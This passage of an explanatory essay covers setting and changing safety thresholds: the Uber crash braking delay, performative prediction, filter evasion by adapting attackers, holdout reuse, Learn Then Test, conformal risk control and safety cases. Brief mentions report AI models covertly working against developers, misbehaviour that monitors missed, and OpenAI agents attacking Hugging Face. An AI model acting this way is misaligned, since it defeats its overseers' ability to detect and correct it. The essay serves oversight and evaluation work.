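The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

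| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | About 45 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
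| 1.2 | 43.2 | It classified her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path, and suppressed emergency braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ended, an alert sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross the road away from a crosswalk.

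The one-second delay was deliberate. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the system suppressed planned braking whenever avoiding a collision would take a very hard or very sudden stop. During that second, the system could check whether the danger was real, or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it had worried about false alarms causing extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. If braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the system would only slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

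Uber's explanation was about safety as well as convenience, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. *Self-Driving Uber Detected, Ignored Pedestrian* (Quinn, 2018) relays a report by The Information that Uber had tuned the software to ignore harmless objects such as plastic bags for a smoother ride. The Information's report relied on two unnamed people and is much weaker evidence than the NTSB's account of the delay.

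The car was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg when the suppression began, based on the recorded speeds. Even if it had started braking immediately, it would probably still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up. The delay made the crash worse, but the system had already lost most of its chance to avoid her.

### The other causes, and what Uber changed

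The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where there was no crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs.

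Uber had removed other protections too. It turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the car's radar could interfere with Uber's. In autumn 2017, it cut the operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to test more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the videos.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, but it objected that Uber had reduced several layers of protection at once. The delay relied on an alert operator, and Uber had weakened its means of keeping operators alert.

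Uber's previous record gave little warning. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and in 33 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle hit the Uber car. Operators can easily notice and report unnecessary hard stops, but they can't see that a car will fail to brake for a pedestrian until one is in the way. On earlier trips, an attentive operator could have stepped in when that happened.

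After the crash, Uber gradually shortened the suppression period, testing the effects, and then removed it. The system could now brake hard to reduce the force of an unavoidable impact, and braking could build up four times as quickly. It kept an object's history when the classification changed and accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, put two people in each car and installed a camera that alerted them when the driver looked away. In a simulation of the crash, Uber found that newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided hitting Herzberg.

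Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, so better detection may have made the old trade-off unnecessary. But the cars were now driving a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe, so the result may not hold on faster roads.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Many AI systems change the behaviour they measure, so a threshold based on past data can become wrong as soon as the developer starts using it. Uber's braking delay, by contrast, did not affect how people crossed the road.

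Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe this mathematically. If a developer deploys a model with settings *θ*, people and institutions respond, and the developer then receives data from a new distribution, *D*(*θ*). The developer should therefore judge the settings by their error on the data they produce:

PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

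Here *Z* is a case and *ℓ* is the loss from the model's prediction. Ordinary testing leaves out the dependence of *D* on *θ*.

Their simplest example is a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. There are two types of coin, with *X* = 1 or *X* = −1. The forecast chance of heads is 1/2 + *θX*, while the true chance is 1/2 + *μX* + *εθX*. The number *μ* is how far each coin's chance of heads would be from 1/2 without any forecast, and *ε* is how strongly the forecast influences the result. With *μ* = 0.2 and *ε* = 0.25, the results for a coin with *X* = 1 are as follows:

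| How the forecaster chooses *θ* | *θ* | Forecast | True chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to data from before any forecasts | 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Retraining until nothing changes | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Lowest error after deployment | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

Of the three settings, the one that fits the old data best has the highest error once it is in use. Retraining on new data improves the forecast until it matches the true chance. But exaggerated forecasts give the lowest error, because they push the two types of coin further apart and make the results easier to predict.

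This could be harmful in lending. Perdomo and colleagues note that charging risky customers more interest makes them more likely to default. A bank's predictions could therefore become more accurate because its customers are doing worse, and this would appear as an improvement on a live accuracy metric.

Developers also cannot always rely on retraining to find a good setting. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If these conditions fail, retraining may never settle. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining does settle, but on the setting with the highest error after deployment.

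Acting on a prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) discusses American schools that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, the predictions look wrong. An AI developer would have the same problem if its staff contacted users a model had flagged as at risk of self-harm. Some of those who came to no harm would have been flagged by mistake, while others would have been safe because the staff helped them. Someone who tuned the threshold on those outcomes would count both groups as mistakes and might raise the threshold, leaving the next person who needed help without it.

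### Users and attackers adapt

People may also change their behaviour deliberately to get a better decision. Strategic classification is the problem of designing classifiers for such people. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) gives the examples of loan applicants who open or close credit cards to raise their credit scores, and students who take easier classes to improve their grades. Their scores and grades rise, but they are no more likely to repay a loan or succeed at university.

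Users of an AI system adapt too. If a filter wrongly blocks a nurse's question, the nurse may add context and try again, which reduces false alarms. Once people who want to cause harm also find wording that gets through, the filter blocks fewer requests, and on a dashboard this could look like a drop in harmful requests.

Attackers can reverse the ranking of two systems by adapting. Suppose one filter judges the wording of a request and another also considers the account's history. On last month's data, with equal numbers of false alarms, the first would have caught 80 of 100 harmful requests and the second 70, so the developer chooses the first. If attackers then learn to disguise half of the requests it would have caught, it catches 40. An account's history is harder to change, so attackers might have disguised only a tenth of the requests the second filter would have caught, leaving it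 with 63. More testing on last month's requests would not have revealed this reversal.

Keeping the threshold secret may slow attackers down, but *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) argues that people will still try to manipulate a system they can't see. It is difficult to predict how they will do it. Many theoretical models assume that people choose the best available manipulation, but *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that real behaviour differs substantially. A developer will therefore have to measure missed harm again once real attackers have had time to adapt.

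### When a target still helps

Developers still need targets, because a gate requires a criterion and a filter requires a threshold. Leaving the decision to experts just replaces one proxy with another. OpenAI's testers were right that something was off, but they didn't identify the danger. A company that cancelled every release because someone felt uneasy would release very little, and it might keep a worse model in service.

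Targets can also make systems safer. OpenAI apparently made sycophancy much less common by scoring it and using the score in training. In the example of the 20 filters, selecting on a noisy metric still helped the developer catch 13 more requests a day. Manheim and Garrabrant note that acting on a metric can weaken its connection to the goal without leaving people worse off than if nobody had acted. They add that extreme interventions can be less effective than moderate ones, so a developer may do better to stop at a reasonable score than to pursue the best possible one.

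A proxy remains useful while the easiest way to improve it is to improve the outcome. Paying off a debt raises a borrower's credit score and makes the borrower safer to lend to, whereas opening a new card may only raise the score. A developer can test a live metric by asking how a team, a model or an attacker could improve it without reducing harm, and how much effort that would take. For example, a team may be able to lower the number of harm reports just by hiding the report button.

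The developer also needs to check the connection between the metric and the harm regularly, using a measure that nobody is trying to improve, such as a random audit of missed harm. Meta's prevalence figures provided such a check, though an imperfect one, when the company set out to reduce mistaken removals. If the metric improves but the audited harm doesn't, the developer should stop using the metric as a gate criterion, but may still be able to use it for other purposes. For example, a high share of thumbs-up ratings was poor evidence for launching an OpenAI model trained to earn them, but the company could still read the conversations users had rated thumbs-down to find out what had gone wrong.

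## How to change a threshold after launch and still trust the numbers

A developer can't avoid these problems by never changing the threshold after launch. Inputs drift as new users arrive and people find new wording, so a threshold that once let little harm through may later let through a lot. After the model is retrained, a score of 0.6 may correspond to a different chance of harm. If the AI system behind a filter becomes more capable, each request the filter misses could do more damage. Sometimes the developer only learns more about how much work a threshold creates, as when Insecurity Insight learned that its original recall target would mean reading 951 articles a week.

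The developer therefore needs a way to change thresholds without fooling itself. This mostly means choosing a new value with one set of data and judging it with another.

### Why the best of 20 settings looks better than it is

Suppose a team tries 20 settings, each with a true error rate of 2%, and tests each one on its own random sample of 2,000 cases. On average a sample contains 40 errors, with a standard deviation of about 6.3. The lowest of the 20 counts is typically about 1.87 standard deviations below the average, or around 28 errors. The team would then report an error rate of 1.4% for the setting that looked best, although it is no better than the others.

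If a gate allowed an error rate of at most 1.5%, each of these settings would have about a 6% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of the 20 would pass would be about 70%.

Selection distorts estimates of missed harm even more, because these estimates usually rest on few cases. If 20 settings each miss 20% of harmful requests, and the team tests each on a separate sample of 100 harmful requests, the one with the best result will appear to miss about 12.5%.

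Teams usually test all their settings on the same data, which reduces the effect. Two nearby thresholds treat most cases identically, so their results rise and fall together. If the correlation between any two of the 20 results were 0.9, the best setting would appear to have an error rate of about 1.8% instead of 1.4%. But an unusually easy sample would make every setting look good, and comparing the settings would not reveal this.

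### Fresh data and later data

The simplest remedy is a fresh holdout. The team chooses a setting on one set of labelled cases, freezes the model, the threshold and the labelling instructions, and then tests that setting once on new cases. With 2,000 new cases, the measured error rate for the setting in the example would average 2% and usually fall between 1.4% and 2.6%.

The holdout has to be separate from the data used to tune the threshold. If one attacker sends 50 versions of the same request and a random split puts 25 in each set, the holdout partly tests whether the filter catches an attack the team has already seen. Keeping all of an account's requests in the same set avoids the most obvious overlap.

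Later data are better than a random split for the final judgement. A holdout from March can't show how a threshold chosen in March will perform in April. If the April result is disappointing, the team should also run the old threshold on the April data. A similar decline under both thresholds would suggest that the traffic changed, while a decline under only the new one would suggest that its earlier result was partly luck.

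If the new threshold fails and the team adjusts it and tests again on the same April data, those data become tuning data too and are no longer a holdout.

### Using a holdout more than once

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used random data to show how reusing a holdout can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 random measurements for each case and assigned each case one of two labels at random, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new cases. A simulated analyst picked measurements that seemed to predict the label in the training data, then kept only those that also seemed to predict it in a holdout of 10,000 cases. With 500 measurements, the finished classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets. Each check had revealed some of the holdout's chance patterns,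 which the analyst then built into the classifier. Cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the same data in different ways, would not have solved the problem.

Their remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout:

1. The analyst submits a measurement to check, such as a classifier's accuracy. The program calculates it on both the training data and the holdout.
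2. If the two results are close, the program returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more than a tolerance, to which the program adds some random noise, it returns the holdout result with noise and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The proof assumes that the holdout cases are independent draws from the same population as future cases. In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, but its answers could be off by up to four percentage points. That margin is small enough to tell 50% from 63%, but too large for a filter with an error rate of 2%. The number of cases needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the tolerance, so cutting the tolerance from four points to half a point takes about 64 times as many cases.

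Dwork and colleagues also describe a cruder version that may suit a small team better, in which a program answers only yes or no. Suppose someone outside the team keeps the holdout, answers "fail" until a setting passes, and then closes it. Because every answer before the first pass is "fail", the team could have listed its settings in advance. Over 20 attempts, the chance that a bad setting passes is therefore at most 20 times the chance in a single test. If each test has a 0.25% chance of passing a bad setting, the total risk is at most 5%. A team that sees exact scores learns much more and can't rely on this calculation.

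### Choosing a threshold with Learn Then Test

Some methods correct for selection as part of choosing the threshold. In *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), the developer treats every candidate threshold as unsafe until the data show otherwise.

Suppose the threshold of the filter that scores a million requests a day was raised from 0.60 to 0.80. At 0.60, the filter catches 80 harmful requests a day and raises 1,000 false alarms. The developer wants to cut false alarms to 500 a day without losing more than 10% of the harmful requests the filter now catches. Over five days, reviewers have confirmed that 400 of the flagged requests were harmful.

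1. List the candidates, the limit on the loss (10%) and the acceptable chance of error (5%) before looking at the results.
2. For each candidate, count how many of the 400 harmful requests it would lose, and calculate how likely so small a loss would be if the true rate were 10%. This probability is the p-value.
3. Start with the most cautious candidate and continue while the p-value is at most 0.05. Stop at the first failure.

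| Threshold | False alarms a day | Harmful requests lost, out of 400 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 800 | 6 | Below 0.001 |
| 0.68 | 620 | 17 | Below 0.001 |
| 0.72 | 480 | 28 | 0.023 |
| 0.76 | 400 | 36 | 0.28 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 150 | Not tested |

The procedure permits 0.72, which also meets the target for false alarms. At 0.76 the sample loss is 9%, below the limit, but 400 cases are too few to rule out a true loss above 10%. Because the order is fixed, the developer can test each candidate at the full 5%. The better-known Bonferroni correction would divide the 5% among the five candidates and require a p-value of 0.01 or less, so the developer would have to stop at 0.68 and would miss the false-alarm target.

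The method guarantees that, in at least 95% of such exercises, every threshold it permits has a true loss within the limit. The developer can therefore use the same data to pick the permitted threshold with the fewest false alarms, without a further correction. The method works with any model, however poor, but it assumes that the labelled cases are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. It may also permit no threshold. A team under pressure to launch might then raise the limit, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

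This guarantee covers only harm that the filter catches at 0.60. To limit the total share of missed harm, the developer would also need to audit a random sample of low-scoring requests, and finding 40 harmful ones there would take about two million reviews.

### Conformal risk control and averages

Conformal risk control offers a weaker guarantee in exchange for a less cautious threshold. It keeps the average loss under a limit α, where the average is over both new cases and the random choice of calibration data (the labelled cases used to set the threshold). As Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) explain in *Conformal Risk Control*, if each loss is at most *B* and the average loss on *n* calibration cases is R̂, the developer chooses the least cautious setting for which

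*n*R̂ / (*n* + 1) + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The second term treats the next case as though it had the worst possible loss. If the 400 calibration cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, each of the 401 has the same chance of being the next case, so keeping the average loss over all 401 below α keeps the expected loss on the next case below α.

In the filter example, losing a harmful request counts as 1 and *B* is 1. At a threshold of 0.76, the calculation gives (36 + 1) / 401, or 9.2%, so conformal risk control permits the threshold that Learn Then Test rejected. Both answers are valid because the methods offer different guarantees. Learn Then Test limits the chance that the chosen threshold breaks the limit, while conformal risk control allows some thresholds to break it as long as others stay far enough under it to compensate.

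An experiment on finding growths in images of the gut shows the difference. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the average share of each growth that the system missed, and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The missed share averaged 9.87% across the splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, it exceeded 10% in about 45% of the splits. That could be acceptable for a company that sets thresholds for hundreds of small services, but an average is a poor guarantee for a single filter against serious harm, where Learn Then Test is safer.

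Conformal risk control also requires that the loss never increase as the setting becomes more cautious. Missed harm meets this condition, because lowering a threshold never makes the filter miss more. The share of flags that are mistaken does not, because it can rise or fall as the threshold drops. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Learn Then Test does not require the condition. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends the conformal method to losses that violate it, but allows some excess risk, by an amount that shrinks as the calibration data grow.

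### What fails when inputs shift

Both guarantees depend on future cases resembling the calibration data. Suppose attackers find a new style of wording that soon accounts for a fifth of the harmful requests that a threshold of 0.60 would catch. If the threshold of 0.72 loses 60% of these and still loses 7% of the rest, the overall loss is 17.6%. The developer's records would still show a 10% limit on the loss, with 95% confidence.

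If harmful requests become more common but otherwise look the same, the guarantee on the share missed still holds, but the number missed rises. A tenfold increase would raise the number of extra harmful requests missed from about six a day to 56. A developer that cares about the number of victims therefore needs to limit the number missed as well as the share.

After a model update, the developer has to recalibrate, because the same threshold now applies to different scores. It should also keep measuring each change against the original baseline. If ten successive changes each lost 10% of the harm the filter still caught, the filter would end up catching only 35% of what it caught at first, although every change had met its limit.

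### Loosening a rollback trigger after it fires

Unlike changing a decision threshold, changing a gate criterion does not alter the system. Suppose a developer plans to roll back a release if reviewers confirm more than three serious harms in the first 100,000 uses. If reviewers confirm five and the developer raises the limit to eight, the release passes even though it is still causing the same harm.

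The team may be right that the old trigger was too strict. If two harms per 100,000 uses is an acceptable rate, a release at that rate would still produce more than three by chance, and fail, about 14% of the time. But the new trigger is much worse at catching bad releases. If the true rate were six, the old trigger would fire 85% of the time and the new one only 15%. The team could have calculated these probabilities before the release, when nobody knew which trigger would give the result they wanted.

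A sensible rule is to apply the existing trigger in full to the release that set it off, and to apply any new trigger only from the next release. Before adopting a new trigger, the developer can check which past releases would have passed under it, including those that had to be withdrawn. The developer should also report results under both the old and new triggers for a while, so that readers can tell whether a rise in successful releases comes entirely from the new definition.

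Teams can loosen a criterion without changing the threshold itself. They might reclassify a serious harm as moderate, exclude a difficult group of users, or extend the observation period until days with few incidents bring the rate down. The rule for changing thresholds has to cover these changes too.

### Change plans written in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal system for planning changes to medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers normally need new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

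- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain the model if necessary, test each change against criteria set in advance, and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

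The changes must keep the device within its intended use. If one fails its tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

A plan for software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might let the threshold move between 0.4 and 0.6, as long as recall stays above 90% on reserved scans and above 85% at every type of hospital. The manufacturer could then respond quickly to a new scanner without having to decide under pressure how many missed strokes are acceptable.

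Such a plan works only for changes that someone foresaw. A narrow plan soon stops being useful, while a very broad one barely constrains the manufacturer. Criteria written early can still be lax, so the FDA's review of them matters. A developer of a chatbot filter can copy the format but usually has no outside body that must approve the plan.

### Safety cases

A change plan sets out which changes a developer may make, and a safety case argues that the resulting system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties that argument to the setting where the system will be used. A safety case for a filter's threshold that is based on requests from vetted businesses therefore doesn't cover the same filter once the public can use it.

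In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", acknowledging that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report, describes the main rules:

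- A second person writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders in research and safety review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
- Auditors get enough access to check the case, and a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines it.

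These rules govern training, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them, but they would suit threshold changes well. The dissenter could ask how many settings the team had tried, and the pause plan could list the findings that would invalidate the new threshold, such as a new style of attack. The vetoes are less reassuring because everyone who holds one works for the company that wants to proceed.

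Westover's more basic objection, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), is that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to argue convincingly that a model capable of serious danger is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on loose judgement under heavy pressure to continue, and companies could carry on dangerously with a "stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to using a safety case as the main protection against a very dangerous model. It is weaker against a narrow claim that reviewers can test, such as that a new threshold misses no more than 10% of the harm the old one caught. The danger is that people will treat good evidence for such a claim as evidence that the model is safe.

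### OpenAI's outside assessors

Outside reviewers can help if they have enough access to find what the developer left out. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes their assignments, and the organisations have published some of the terms of their agreements.

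| Assessor | Subject | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors missed | The first phase covers that run only |
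| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests measure deception and similar behaviour | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by studying models' internal workings | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

In September, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to that. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack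 messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The agreements also include some protections. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests the company refused. Its full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

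Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but finds they fall short of Altman's promise. That seems fair. The missing access is especially important for detecting selection error. A final report may show one threshold with an excellent result, while the 19 that failed appear only in an engineer's messages or memory. An assessor who sees only the documents the company chooses to share can check the arithmetic but may never learn how many thresholds the company tried.

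The timing of outside review matters for a similar reason. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problems behind an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, arose too early in development for tests of the finished model to catch. An outsider who arrives after a team has chosen its threshold is likewise too late to catch problems in how the team chose it. The first assignments for embedded evaluators focus on models in training and internal use, so they don't provide an outside check on changes to public filters.

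### A complete change to the filter

The developer of the example filter could move its threshold as follows:

1. **Set the limits.** The written plan aims for no more than 500 false alarms a day and a loss of no more than 10% of the harmful requests caught at 0.60, or eight a day. It lists the candidate thresholds, the labelling rules and the rollback trigger. Someone outside the product team signs it.
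2. **Choose the threshold.** Learn Then Test, applied to the 400 confirmed harmful requests, permits 0.72. This removes 520 false alarms a day and adds between five and six missed harms. The change is worthwhile unless a missed harm is more than about 90 times as bad as a false alarm. For the jump to 0.80, the break-even figure was 30.
3. **Run it in shadow on later data.** For ten more days, the filter acts at 0.60 and records what it would have done at 0.72. Reviewers confirm 800 harmful requests. The new threshold passes if it would have lost no more than 65 of them, and the team gets one attempt.
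4. **Release it to a tenth of traffic and audit the gap.** For two weeks, reviewers read every request in this group that scores between 0.60 and 0.72. That is about 53 a day, or less than three hours' work. A smaller random audit continues below 0.60, where a new kind of harm might appear.
5. **Apply the rollback trigger.** The developer returns to 0.60 if reviewers find 17 or more harmful requests in the gap during those two weeks. If the threshold performs as expected, they will find about eight, and the trigger will fire less than 1% of the time. If the true loss is twice the limit, it will fire about 90% of the time.
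6. **Expand and keep checking.** After general release, reviewers read a random 200 of the roughly 526 requests in the gap each day. With the 554 that the filter still flags, they read about 750 requests a day, compared with 1,080 before the change.

The audit therefore takes less than half the reviewing time that the change saves. A team that used all the saved time for other work would lose its only direct evidence about the harm it had decided to let through.

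This procedure gives good evidence about one change to one filter under recent conditions. It would not catch an attacker who waited for general release, and it gives only a loose upper bound on the harm that scores below 0.60.

### Urgent fixes

The main objection to this procedure is that it takes too long. The shadow run and limited rollout last 24 days, during which the filter raises roughly 12,000 false alarms that an immediate change to 0.72 would have avoided. If those are mostly minor annoyances, the delay is reasonable. An immediate change to 0.80 would have let through about 720 additional harmful requests over the same period.

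But some changes can't wait 24 days. If attackers find a way past the filter, the developer should lower the threshold or add a blocking rule the same day. The extra false alarms will be easy to see, and the developer can undo the change once it has a better fix. The developer should also be able to return to a previously validated threshold without new approval, unless attackers have already learned to beat it.

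Urgent changes that loosen a filter are harder. Suppose a filter starts blocking people who ask what to do after an accidental overdose. Someone could die as a result, so waiting for a full validation would be wrong. The developer could loosen the threshold only for that topic, have reviewers audit the newly permitted requests from the first day, and make the exception expire after a week unless the evidence supports keeping it. Someone outside the team should approve the change, even if only by phone.

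A temporary fix needs a short expiry date because it can easily become permanent once the complaints stop. The developer should count how often teams use the emergency route. If half of all changes go through it, the ordinary procedure is probably too slow, and hiring more reviewers or preparing labelled data in advance would be safer than continuing to treat routine changes as emergencies.
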